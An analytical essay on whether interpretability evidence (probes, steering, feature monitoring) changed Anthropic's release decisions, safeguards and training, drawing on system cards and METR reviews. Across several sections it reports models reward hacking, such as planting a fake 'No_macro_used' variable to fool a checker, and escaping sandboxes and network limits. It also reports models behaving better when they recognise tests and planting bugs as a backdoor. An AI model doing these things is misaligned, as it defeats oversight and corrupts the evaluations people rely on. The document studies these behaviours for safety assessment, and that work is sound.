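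An exercise at Anthropic shows the benefit of pooling evidence streams with different weaknesses. Researchers trained a model to plant bugs in code only after it had worked across several sessions with the same memory file. The alignment audit missed this behavior. Anthropic's monitoring catches the behavior when it occurs, and the tools that monitor training flag the data that produced it. Detecting this flaw therefore depended on monitoring rather than the audit, but an audit might catch a different flaw before a model does any real work.

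The order in which evidence arrives causes a separate problem. The Shapley–Shubik index treats all 24 orders as equally likely, but a company can't monitor staff use of a model before staff have it. If monitoring always comes last, only six orders remain. Behavioral evidence and internals each get the credit in three of them, so the internals' share rises from a quarter to a half, even though the points are unchanged.

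Leave-one-out can also mislead in cases of substitution, when early evidence of a problem cuts other testing short. Suppose the behavioral and internals-based evidence arrives first and brings the total to exactly 20, so the executives delay the release and cancel the remaining tests. Without the internals-based evidence, the company would have continued testing, collected the other 11 points, and still delayed the release, with a total of 23. But an analyst who has only the company's records would see two streams, find that removing the internals-based evidence leaves 12 points, and wrongly conclude that it was essential. She needs to know which tests the company had planned as well as which it ran.

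Running the tracks in parallel, as Anthropic did during the 24 hours, avoids some of this. No track had to wait for another, and the team could read the results together. But the review couldn't include the evidence that turned out to matter most, because it came from wider use, which the review had not yet approved.

### METR's request for critical evidence

Outsiders have to guess at these points and thresholds. The company knows more and could tell readers which evidence its conclusion depends on. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models and reviews developers' risk assessments, asked Anthropic to do this in October 2025.

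In a pilot report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Part of its argument was that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks and couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low but found the relative importance of the evidence unclear. For example, Anthropic cited evaluations, informal early tests and the model's similarity to earlier models to show that Opus 4 was unreliable, and METR wanted to know how much each mattered.

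METR suggested that Anthropic identify the critical evidence, meaning evidence that would change the conclusion if it "came out different or was found to be incorrect". The first condition reverses the evidence, and the second usually just removes it. In the invented tally, behavioral evidence is critical under both conditions, internals and monitoring are critical only under the first, and external testing is critical under neither. To give METR a useful answer, Anthropic would therefore need to state which conditions make each stream critical.

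METR classed this as a minor issue, meaning it was very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. That seems right for a reviewer who, like METR, could see nonpublic material and question Anthropic's staff. The issue matters more to anyone trying to work out what interpretability contributed, because a list of sources doesn't show which evidence the conclusion depended on and which only agreed with it.

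### Load-bearing claims in the 2026 risk reports

Anthropic's later reports go part of the way. In Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, the company bases its case against hidden harmful goals on three claims:

1. its training methods are unlikely to produce such goals;
2. its alignment assessment found no evidence of them;
3. the model is very unlikely to be capable of hiding them from that assessment.

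Anthropic thinks no single claim is sufficient, but that together they make the chance of such goals very low. That leaves open whether two would be enough. The value of one claim can also depend on another. A search that finds nothing is reassuring only if the model couldn't have hidden what the searchers were looking for, so if claim 3 fails, claim 2 loses much of its value.

Evidence from model internals supports more than one of these claims. Under claim 1, Anthropic is "further reassured" by a limited amount of such work on recent models. Under claim 2, the alignment assessment draws on interpretability along with simulated scenarios, monitoring of early use and external testing. Claim 3 also includes exploratory interpretability work. A leave-one-out analysis would have to remove this evidence from all three claims, and weakening each one slightly could matter more than weakening a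 single claim by a larger amount.

The same report has a section of load-bearing claims, which METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes as determining whether the assessment would still apply to other models in the near future. METR wanted the section to also claim that no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale in a way that might give it greater opportunities for sabotage than it has at Anthropic. If that claim were false, part of the argument would be much weaker.

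Such a list of load-bearing claims helps readers see which assumptions to watch, but it doesn't show which evidence is critical. A decision could depend on the claim that a model has no hidden goals without depending on any single piece of evidence for that claim. If audits, probes and months of ordinary use all support it, the claim might still be well supported without the probes. To answer METR's 2025 request in full, Anthropic would have to apply the test to the evidence as well as to the claims.

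A counterfactual test would also need thresholds. METR complained that Anthropic never said, even roughly, how much misbehavior, or what kind, would count against its claim that the model had no dangerous goals. Without thresholds, nobody can work out how a worse result would have affected the conclusion.

METR's own judgment better shows which parts mattered. It was "uncertain" about claim 3 but agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. That public use is part of the reason METR could reach its conclusion in March without fully accepting claim 3. Anthropic's executives didn't have that evidence when they released the model in February, so claim 3 may have been indispensable to their decision.

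In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, which covers four kinds of catastrophic risk, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research and development as very low. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR said the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR thought a survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. It also objected to the wider argument. Still, discounting weak evidence left this conclusion without adequate support, whereas METR's doubts about claim 3 had not overturned the conclusion on sabotage.

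In the April *Alignment Risk Update*, Anthropic came closer to saying how much each part of its argument mattered. It considered six ways Mythos Preview might contribute to serious harm and graded each mitigating factor as weak or moderate. For example, for the possibility that the model plants security holes in code, Anthropic graded the model's likely lack of any inclination to do so as moderate, along with monitoring and other security measures.

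These grades apply to factors, not to the evidence behind them. The judgment about the model's inclinations draws on audits, steering, staff use and checks on training, but Anthropic gives it a single grade. In a section on observations that could change the risk assessment, Anthropic warns that "many findings could render key parts of this assessment inapplicable" to a similar future model, but doesn't name any. The description of staff use as the primary mitigation and steering as some further evidence is more informative than the grade or the warning, since it at least ranks two streams that bear on the same problem.

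Anthropic's overall argument has two parts, one about whether the model would attempt something harmful and one about whether it would succeed. The natural way to combine them is to multiply:

risk = P(attempt) × P(success if it tries)

Suppose an internals-based finding raises the chance of an attempt from 1% to 3%, and the company would hold the model back if the risk of a successful attempt reached 0.2%. If an attempt has a 10% chance of success, the finding raises that risk from 0.1% to 0.3%, and the company holds the model back. If better monitoring has cut the chance of success to 2%, the risk rises only from 0.02% to 0.06%, and the release goes ahead. The finding is just as strong in both cases, but its effect on the decision depends on how good the monitoring is, so a company can't rank the finding properly without stating both the chance of an attempt and the chance that it succeeds.

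Anthropic has since named at least one kind of evidence that affected its view, and that evidence came from models' behavior rather than their activations. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 cites increased uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations and refers readers to Anthropic's August Risk Report.

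## Mitigations and training changes prompted by findings about model internals

Interpretability's influence is easier to test in a safeguard than in a release decision. A company makes a release decision once and can't repeat it with one piece of evidence removed, but a safeguard produces a decision for every conversation. If part of the safeguard reads the model's activations, engineers can switch that part off, run the rest on the same conversations and count how many outcomes change. The rule *f* in *D* = *f*(*I*, *B*, *C*) is mostly an unwritten habit of the executives when the decision is about a release, but in a safeguard it is a computer program that anyone with access can run with different values of *I*.

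Dependence is therefore much easier to test for a mitigation than for a release. But the test only shows what the safeguard would do with a part missing, and a company that had never had that part would probably have built something else in its place. Changes to a model's training are harder to test than safeguards, because developers can rarely afford to train a model twice.

### Probes that screen for misuse

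AI companies run classifiers alongside their chatbots to block help with things like biological weapons. One common kind is a language model that reads the text of the conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that Anthropic's early version added 23.7% to the cost of running the protected model. It also raised the refusal rate on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals.

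A probe can do the same job by reading the protected model's activations instead of the text. For each token it computes

score = *w* · *x* + *b*

where *x* is the list of activations, and *w* and *b* are numbers learned in training. The model has to compute *x* anyway in order to answer, so the probe adds only one weighted sum per token. Google has already put probes into its products: *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) thanks a team there for adding them to production Gemini deployments.

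*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) directly compares a probe with text classifiers. Anthropic's researchers recorded the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, the model they wanted to protect, on exchanges between users and the model. They scored each exchange with a text classifier, a fine-tuned version of Claude Sonnet 4, and trained the probe to reproduce the scores from the activations. Scores give the probe more information than yes-or-no labels because they distinguish a borderline exchange, scored 0.6, from a clear one, scored 0.99.

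The researchers calibrated every system to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. This held false alarms equal, so they could compare the systems on how often attacks succeeded and how much compute each system needed. On exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the best probe performed nearly as well as the text classifiers, one of which was built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. Probes combined with the Haiku classifier could stop more attacks than that classifier alone, with a hundredth of the compute.

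It may seem odd that adding a component makes a system cheaper. The saving is possible because a probe can read every exchange and pass only the suspicious ones to the text classifier. If it passes on a share *p*, then

average cost = cost of probe + *p* × cost of text classifier

Even if the probe used no compute, this kind of screening could cut compute a hundredfold only if the text classifier ran on no more than 1% of exchanges.

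The gain in protection comes from combining a probe with a text classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* found that the two make more independent errors than two text classifiers do. If a safeguard averages two equally noisy scores whose errors have variance σ² and correlation ρ, the variance of the average is σ²(1 + ρ)/2. Averaging therefore reduces the variance by 10% if ρ is 0.8, but by 40% if ρ is 0.2. With less noise in the scores, the designers can block more harmful exchanges without refusing more harmless ones. Adding a probe to a text classifier can therefore help more than adding a second text classifier, even if the probe is slightly worse on its own.

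### What a company would use instead of a probe

Without the probe, a company has at least two options. It can run the text classifier on everything, which costs much more, or keep the same budget and run it on much less. The table compares these options with the tested system. The costs are relative, and the last row comes from simple arithmetic, not an experiment.

| Safeguard | Protection | Cost of screening |
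|---|---|---|
| Probe combined with text classifier | Above the baseline | 1 |
| Text classifier on every exchange | Baseline | 100 |
| Probe alone | Near the baseline | Close to 0 |
| Text classifier on a random 1% of exchanges | Misses at least 99% of harmful exchanges | 1 |

Without probes, a company would probably use a costlier text classifier or a smaller, weaker one rather than leave the model unprotected. Anthropic's history supports this, since it had a text-only system a year earlier and considered its cost practical.

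The probe also learned from the scores of a text classifier, the method it partly replaces. Without text classifiers, its makers would have had to label the exchanges some other way. Interpretability's counterfactual contribution is therefore a safeguard that uses less compute and works somewhat better, not the ability to recognize harmful requests.

Interpretability could change a release decision by making a safeguard cheaper, without providing any evidence about whether the model is safe. Suppose a company won't release a model without a misuse safeguard, and expects to earn 15% more than it costs to run the model. A classifier that adds 23.7% to that cost would turn the profit into a loss. A probe that cost a hundredth as much as the classifier would add only about 0.24%, so the release would depend on having the probe. If the company expected to earn 40% more than its costs, it would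 release the model with either safeguard, and the probe would affect only its profit. These margins are invented, and the 2025 and 2026 systems are too different for the hundredfold saving to carry over exactly.

### Evaluation awareness and the training of Claude Opus 4.5

A finding about a model's internals influences the model through a training change only if the finding prompted the change and the change affected the model. Training the model with and without the change would test only whether the change had an effect. Evidence about whether the finding prompted the change has to come from what the developer says it found, what it says it changed, and whether it says one led to the other.

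The steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, described earlier, was part of a larger investigation. Anthropic had noticed that the model remarked on being tested more often as training went on. Outside testers at the UK's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit Apollo Research had noticed such remarks too. The table lists the main evidence from the model's September 2025 system card.

| Source of evidence | Result | Needs access to internals? |
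|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated audits | The model refused or objected because it suspected a test in about 13% of transcripts | No |
| AI Security Institute | It mentioned being tested in 16.6% of cases, against 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 | No |
| Apollo Research | It referred clearly to being tested in 58% of cases, against 22% for Claude Opus 4.1 | No |
| Review of training transcripts | It made similar remarks, mostly in training scenarios about high-stakes alignment problems | No |
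| Features compared early and late in training | Several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten that grew most on misalignment tests | Yes |
| Steering on 100 scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave | Misbehavior rose from 0% to at most 8–9% | Yes |

In the steering experiment, suppressing ten random features for comparison caused no misbehavior. Most of the other vectors Anthropic tried raised misbehavior to between 1% and 5% or left it at zero. Even the worst result was below the rate of about 11% for Claude Sonnet 4 without steering.

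The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, mentions both the model's remarks and the internal representations. It says Anthropic tried "to mitigate these issues" by removing parts of training that it suspected of making evaluation awareness worse. In particular, Anthropic did not train Opus 4.5 on scenarios that deliberately offer a chance to do something seriously wrong, which it had used to train Sonnet 4.5. It did not add any data to discourage the model from recognizing tests.

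This is an explicit link between an internals-based finding and a training change. But "these issues" also covers the behavioral finding, so the text doesn't show whether either finding alone would have been enough. The behavioral evidence was strong, and it contributed most to locating the cause. Anthropic's reviewers had read training transcripts and found the remarks mostly in scenarios about high-stakes alignment problems. In the behavioral part of the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic already suspected that the awareness came from expanded harmlessness training, but at that point it called for more realistic tests as the remedy.

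The evidence from model internals was better at showing why the problem mattered. Anthropic considered discarding the runs in which the model said it had recognized a test and scoring the rest, but pointed out that this fails if the model can recognize a test without saying so. The steering results suggested that the model was doing this. In one scenario, it refused to delete incriminating files and did not mention a test, but it deleted them when researchers suppressed a representation of being tested.

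That weakened the case for discarding runs and leaving the training alone. But discarding runs was already a poor option on some tests. In a set of scenarios about sabotaging research, Sonnet 4.5 remarked on the test every time, so no runs would have remained. Anthropic would probably have changed the training even without the internals-based evidence, though perhaps with less urgency. If steering had shown that the awareness made no difference to the model's conduct, Anthropic would have had a better reason to leave the training as it was. Either finding alone would probably have led to the removal, but nobody outside the company can rule out that it took both.

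### Whether removing the training data worked

The change had no lasting effect on how often the model remarked on being tested. An early version of Opus 4.5 made such remarks less often than Sonnet 4.5, but they became more frequent during training and ended up about as common as Sonnet 4.5's. Anthropic suspects that the increase came partly from another part of the training, which taught the model to think about the motives behind a user's prompt, since testing the model is one possible motive.

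Steering gave a more favorable result. Suppressing evaluation awareness in Opus 4.5 increased misbehavior only slightly, and only in a few settings. It had no effect on two of three tests of harmful actions by AI agents. In the automated audits, it increased misbehavior modestly, but suppressing random features also caused a smaller increase. Anthropic judged that awareness influenced the model's conduct noticeably less than in Sonnet 4.5, and that the training change was partly effective.

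That conclusion seems to depend much more on the internals-based evidence than the change itself did. From the model's remarks alone, Anthropic would have seen the same level of awareness as before and might have concluded that removing the data had failed. Anthropic warns that the two experiments are not directly comparable because they used somewhat different vectors and tests. They also involved different models, so something other than the removed data could explain the weaker effect.

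A controlled test would train two copies of Opus 4.5 that differ only in whether their training includes the removed scenarios. Anthropic ran a similar small-scale test to check whether the model hid information in its written reasoning. It trained one copy of the base model on the original reasoning from 11,000 math transcripts and another on paraphrases, and the two copies performed about equally well. A similar comparison could show whether the removed scenarios cause evaluation awareness, if their effect appears after so little training, but it would not show why Anthropic removed them.

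Two other findings from Opus 4.5's internals led only to recommendations. In one test, investigators gave the model search results containing fabricated stories about Anthropic, and it answered the user without mentioning them. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found two active features, one for ignoring prompt injections (instructions planted in material that a model reads) and one for holding back one's true thoughts. Researchers then found the same pattern in a sample of training transcripts, including one in which the model silently ignored a planted instruction to write in capitals. Anthropic called for further research into its training against prompt injection but reported no change to that training.

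Something similar appeared in the model's behavior. When researchers had it write an outsider's analysis of the conversation about Anthropic, 12 of 30 analyses mentioned that the answer could seem uncooperative or deceptive. The other finding was that a feature for fraud and deception became active even during harmless role-play. Anthropic recommended explaining more carefully to models, in prompts or in training, when role-play is acceptable. For both findings, the card records concern about the training but no decision to change it.

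### Monitoring activations while Mythos Preview learned

Anthropic looked for problems inside Claude Mythos Preview during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score, including cheating that the scorer misses. Anthropic chose features for concepts such as reward hacking, deception and distress, and periodically measured them on samples of the model's attempts. It flagged an attempt if a feature's peak activation reached the 99th percentile of a reference set.

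A threshold like this flags about one in a hundred ordinary transcripts for each feature, even if nothing is wrong, so a Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. Anthropic discarded those with a harmless explanation, such as a model reading about deception, and researchers read the most worrying of the rest.

Anthropic says it "sometimes mitigated training issues" found in this way. This is a clearer link than the one for Opus 4.5, because Anthropic credits the monitoring with raising the issues and mentions no behavioral finding alongside it. But Anthropic is vaguer about the result, and doesn't say which issues it mitigated, how many there were, or what it did about them. It might have repaired a broken task, removed some data or changed how it scored answers.

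Anthropic never used the feature activations as a direct training signal, so the monitoring could influence training only if somebody acted on the results. There is good reason not to train on the activations directly, because a model that is penalized whenever a deception feature is active might learn to deceive without activating it, and the monitor would then stop working.

Anthropic also reviewed training transcripts as text, which bears on whether it would have found the same issues without the monitoring. It had Claude Opus 4.6 summarize several hundred thousand transcripts and rate how concerning each was. The review showed that the model being trained sometimes got around network restrictions to download data that made its task easier. The model attempted this in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. The review also flagged attempts to gain more access than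 the task allowed in about 0.2% of episodes.

In one published example from the feature monitoring, the model was supposed to work in a web browser, but it opened the computer's application finder and used it to run commands. Features for snooping and for bypassing security were active as it did so. The text review had found much the same behavior, with the model escaping from restricted graphical interfaces to run commands. If Anthropic mitigated that problem, it probably didn't need to read activations to discover it.

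Another example would have been easier to miss. The model had to delete some files, but a bug in the task left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. This solved the task and could look reasonable in a summary. The monitoring flagged the episode because a feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active. Anthropic worried that rewarding such episodes could teach the model to ignore restrictions that it internally represents as moral. A reviewer reading the transcript might have noticed the missing tool, but would have had less reason to think the episode was harmful. If any training repair depended on the monitoring, it was more likely a repair for an episode like this one.

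In another episode, a model was told not to use macros (small programs that automate steps) but used them anyway, and added an unused variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". An activation verbalizer described this as a trick to mislead an automatic checker, though the model had written nothing about being graded. A careful reader of the code could have caught the false label. The evidence from the model's internals concerned its motive, and Anthropic didn't test whether the hidden reasoning about a grader caused the behavior.

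When researchers tried to trace some of the model's overly aggressive actions back to training, they had more success searching the training data than studying the model's internals. In some cases they searched for phrases or commands from the unwanted behavior and found examples that had rewarded something very similar. They had trouble linking changes in behavior to particular internal representations, partly because the effect of a feature often changed during training. A simple word search could therefore be more useful here than the study of features to a company deciding which training data to repair.

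### Training changes without evidence from internals

Anthropic also changes its training for reasons unrelated to interpretability. Its pilot report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025) has an appendix on how early alignment evaluations influenced the model's training. The accompanying evaluation materials are behavioral and include an automated auditor that tests the model in conversation, an evaluation by Apollo Research, a small test for bias toward AI in news, and classifiers that read the model's written reasoning.

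The same report describes another change that needed no access to activations. Anthropic's training had put some pressure on Opus 4 that likely discouraged it from revealing harmful information in its written reasoning. This made the reasoning less trustworthy as evidence. Anthropic moved away from that practice for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 so it could rely on their reasoning somewhat more.

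Anthropic revises its training between models, often in response to behavior, so a revision in a later system card that follows a finding about internals may have had another cause. The order of events alone is therefore not good evidence of influence. The link that Anthropic draws in the Opus 4.5 card is better evidence, and its statement about Mythos Preview is better still, even without the details.

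The pilot report also contains a rare statement of when evidence from a model's internals would count for more. Earlier, similar models had been unreliable, which Anthropic took as one sign that Opus 4 wasn't faking its own unreliability. Without that experience, Anthropic wrote, it would have been more concerned about deliberate underperformance and would have hoped to rely somewhat more on such evidence. By that reasoning, interpretability is most likely to change what a developer does when a new model differs sharply from earlier ones.

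## What outsiders can infer from published release records

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, release similar models on June 1. Alder's executives had doubts about their model and agreed to release it only if a steered audit came back clean, which it did. Birch's executives had settled on the date in March. Their researchers ran the same audit and got the same clean result, but nobody at Birch would have postponed the launch over a bad one. Alder's decision depended on evidence from the model's internals, whereas at Birch the evidence only ratified a decision the executives had already made.

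Alder and Birch can publish identical system cards, and every sentence in them can be true. Both companies ran the audit, found nothing alarming and then released the model. Both can also write that their testing informed the release, which is true of Alder, and few people would call it a lie if Birch wrote it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 opens its key sentence with "Informed by the testing described here", and the card for Claude Opus 4.6, published five months later, uses the same words.

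Alder and Birch differ in how their executives would have responded to a bad result, but a card describes only the result they got. Cards also give a skewed sample of decisions, because companies usually publish them with releases. If an internal finding permanently stops a release, the company may never publish a card. If the finding leads to repairs, the card describes the repaired model, and the company chooses whether to mention the version it held back. Most published cases therefore involve reassuring evidence, which is when Alder and Birch look most alike.

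### Observations that separate influence from ratification

An observation helps to tell Alder from Birch only if one of them is more likely to produce it. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

odds of influence after the observation = odds before × P(observation if influenced) / P(observation if ratified)

The probabilities below are invented. The last column assumes that a reader starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the evidence influenced the decision.

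| Observation | Probability if influenced | Probability if ratified | Ratio | Chance of influence afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long interpretability section in the card | 90% | 90% | 1 | 20% |
| Finding described beside the decision | 60% | 60% | 1 | 20% |
| Launch date moved soon after the finding | 40% | 10% | 4 | 50% |
| Company states that the finding reversed its judgment | 20% | 1% | 20 | 83% |
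| No such statement | 80% | 99% | 0.81 | 17% |

The length of a system card's interpretability section doesn't indicate whether the findings influenced the release, because a company that ignores its interpretability team can still publish everything the team wrote. The Sonnet 4.5 system card devotes about 26 pages to the model's internals. About three pages explain how Anthropic decided to release the model, and they mention only automated tests of dangerous capabilities and comparisons with earlier models.

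A changed launch date is better evidence, but outsiders need to know the original date and when the finding arrived. They also have to rule out other causes, such as a security incident in the same week. Dated drafts would remove most of this doubt. If Monday's draft recommends a general release, researchers get an alarming steering result on Wednesday, and Friday's draft recommends restricted access, the only other explanations are events from that same week.

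The revision histories that companies publish don't show how a release decision was made. The one in the Claude Mythos Preview card, for example, starts on publication day, after the decision. Anthropic updated the card a day later, and the history lists corrections to two typos, a quotation attributed to the wrong model and an outside group's findings, along with a renamed index.

A stated reversal is rarer and much more informative. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low" and attributed the change to the cybersecurity incidents mentioned earlier. Readers therefore have the old judgment, the new one and the cause. The dates are consistent with this explanation, since Anthropic disclosed the first incidents on July 30, before its August Risk Report and the September 1 card. If a card attributed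 a similar change to a steering result, that would be strong public evidence that interpretability had influenced a stated level of risk. The attribution could still be untrue, but a company has little to gain from inventing a reason to call its own model riskier.

### The Claude releases as a before-and-after comparison

Anthropic's releases are close to a natural experiment, because the company started using interpretability in its release testing partway through the series. The table gives the main evidence for seven models.

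| Model | Evidence from internals | Anthropic's conclusion | Stated connection with the release or its assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 (2025) | None of significance | Sabotage risk very low | None |
| Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Suppressing evaluation awareness raised misbehavior from 0% to at most 8–9% | Awareness explains part of the good behavior, but the model is at least as well aligned as older ones | All testing "informed" the release |
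| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Steered audits, features and other internal methods | Overall misbehavior similar to Opus 4.5 | Increases in some misbehavior did not affect the deployment assessment |
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Model privately considered that it was being tested in about 29% of audit transcripts | Misalignment risk very low, but higher than before | Withheld largely because of cyber capabilities |
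| Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Awareness shaped a choice in 35% of audit transcripts | Misalignment risk low | Incidents raised the stated risk |
| Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | The same measure gave 36% | Misalignment risk low | Risk level carried over from August |
| Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | The same measure gave 43% | Misalignment risk low | Awareness makes real-world behavior harder to predict |

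Opus 4 is the baseline, a model Anthropic released without relying on a clean result from its internals. Anthropic audited it with well over a dozen behavioral methods and hundreds of hours of human testing, but later wrote that it "did not use mechanistic interpretability tools" in any significant way. Its evidence on evaluation awareness came from what the model wrote. About 5% of the conversations in the automated audit contained clear signs that the model suspected a test, and its behavior changed little in those conversations.

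The Sonnet 4.5 system card was Anthropic's first to include interpretability. On 50 prompts that tempted the model to sabotage research, using steering to suppress its evaluation awareness, as described earlier, raised misbehavior from zero to a few percent. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more than 40% of the time without steering. On tests involving financial crimes, Sonnet 4.5's rate stayed at zero even with steering. In steered audits, its behavior was never more concerning on average than that of Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1. An executive could reasonably have concluded that, even when it didn't suspect a test, the new model was no worse than ones the company was already selling.

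Anthropic also checked whether the features mattered without steering. Using 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model, it examined whether stronger evaluation-related features predicted better behavior when the model had written nothing about a test. They did, but only slightly better than chance. This supports the claim that unstated awareness influenced the model, but suggests that the effect was small without steering.

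The final version of Sonnet 4.5 could realistically have done worse. When researchers suppressed evaluation awareness in an earlier version, it sometimes misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4. If the final model had done the same, Anthropic would have found it harder to argue that alignment had improved, but the formal release rules might still have allowed its release. Sonnet 4.5 fell below the policy's threshold for a "notably more capable" model, so the policy required no further testing, and the Responsible Scaling Officer's determination concerned the safeguards its capabilities called for. The executives would have had to hold the model back by choice, and the system card doesn't indicate whether they would have.

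For Opus 4.6, Anthropic used steering on a wider set of tests, including deception, sycophancy and knowledge of biology. In an unusually direct statement about influence, Anthropic also reported in the card that the model had become better at concealing sabotage and took more unauthorized actions when operating a computer, but that none of these increases "rose to levels that affected our deployment assessment". The assessment would therefore have been the same without those behavioral findings. The statement does not specify what level would have mattered, and it does not cover reassuring results, on which the assessment may have depended.

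### Two readings of the Mythos Preview card

Secondary accounts differ on what the main internal result for Mythos Preview measured, which outsiders need to know before they can judge how executives weighed it. The 29% in the table is the share of audit transcripts in which the model privately considered that it was being tested. Failure-First, a project that compared the card with its own research on AI failures, describes the 29% as private awareness of violating safety rules. For evaluation awareness, it gives 7.6% of audit turns. A share of turns will usually be smaller than a share of transcripts, since one suspicious turn is enough to count a whole transcript, but that doesn't explain why the 29% has two descriptions.

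Readers have also drawn different conclusions about why Anthropic withheld the model. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, accepts Anthropic's explanation that the model's hacking skills made a general release too dangerous. Others have read the same card as evidence that Anthropic no longer trusted its evaluations to judge such a capable model. If they are right, interpretability could have been central to the decision, because it showed that the model could tell when it was being tested and didn't say so.

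Anthropic's next release also favors the cyber reading. On April 16, nine days after publishing the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, an ordinary upgrade to Opus 4.6. Its card describes much of the same internal monitoring. If Anthropic had lost confidence in its tests generally, it would have had reason to hold back Opus 4.7 too. This is not conclusive, since Anthropic might have trusted the tests for Opus 4.7 but not for a much more capable model. But the later release is more useful evidence than another close reading of the Mythos Preview card, because it shows what the company did when the tests were similar and the capabilities were less alarming.

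### Rising evaluation awareness and an unchanged rating

By late 2026, Anthropic was reporting evaluation awareness as a single percentage for each model. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

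These figures leave out transcripts where awareness had no visible effect, because those score 5 or less. At least 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts therefore involved awareness, and the true share could be much higher. The figures can't be compared with the 29% for Mythos Preview, which counted transcripts where the model considered that it might be in a test, whether or not this changed its behavior.

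cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behavior, in either direction or size. The score shows that awareness shaped a choice but not whether the model became more honest, more cautious or more willing to play along with a scenario it thought was fake. This seems to me a fair objection.

The Sonnet 4.5 card used cruder methods, but it reported how much more the model misbehaved when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested, which is closer to what someone deciding on a release needs to know.

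Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the release on November 9. Fable 5.2 went to all users, while Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards, went to organizations that apply for access. The stated risk from misalignment was low, as it had been for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Outsiders can't conclude from this rating alone that the increase of eight percentage points in evaluation awareness had no effect on the assessment.

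But other evidence had improved over the same period. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic ran the models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to confine a model's actions. Mythos 5.1 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 21% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. The rating could have stayed the same because Anthropic gave neither change much weight, or because the improvement in sandbox behavior offset the worse results on awareness.

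The sandbox result might also look better than it should because Mythos 5.2 recognizes more tests. The formula from the background section allows a rough check, assuming each model recognized sandbox tests as often as the audit figures suggest and never broke out when it did. The breakout rates when the models suspected nothing would then be 0.21/0.65, or about 32%, for Mythos 5.1 and 0.031/0.57, or about 5%, for Mythos 5.2. To explain the whole drop, Mythos 5.2 would have to have recognized about 90% of the sandbox tests, rather than the 43% the audit figures suggest. That remains possible because the audit figures come from different scenarios.

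The same problem affects the whole series. If the outcome is how restrictive a release was, then between any two models

change in outcome = effect of interpretability + effect of new capabilities + effect of new tests + effect of new policy

Outsiders can see only the net change in Anthropic's release decisions from one model to the next, not how much each factor contributed. Opus 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 all went on general release, so the net change across those models is roughly zero. Interpretability may have had no effect, or greater capabilities may have pushed Anthropic toward caution while reassuring interpretability results pushed it back toward release. The change between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview is large, but a jump in hacking ability is enough to explain it.

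Anthropic's release policy changed along with its models. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 under numbered safety levels, whereas its later cards rate several kinds of risk separately. The August 2026 Anthropic Risk Report describes new thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons, as well as changes to governance and review. Comparing Anthropic with a developer that never adopted interpretability would help only if that developer's models, tests and rules had otherwise changed in the same way.

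The series shows how Anthropic's testing changed. In 2025 the company released a frontier model without significant use of internals-based tools, and a year later its cards routinely included evidence from such tools. This is good evidence that people inside the company thought the work was worth funding. But they could have valued it for diagnosing problems, planning training or designing better tests, even if it never changed a release decision.

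### What METR learned from nonpublic material

For its review of the Opus 4 sabotage report, METR had access that ordinary readers lack. It received the unredacted text, a draft review by an internal team whose job is to challenge Anthropic's safety case, and sample data from the alignment tests. It also received the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 fell below an important threshold for autonomy. METR then asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that no one had trained the model to hide its abilities and that METR had seen all the information essential to judging those abilities.

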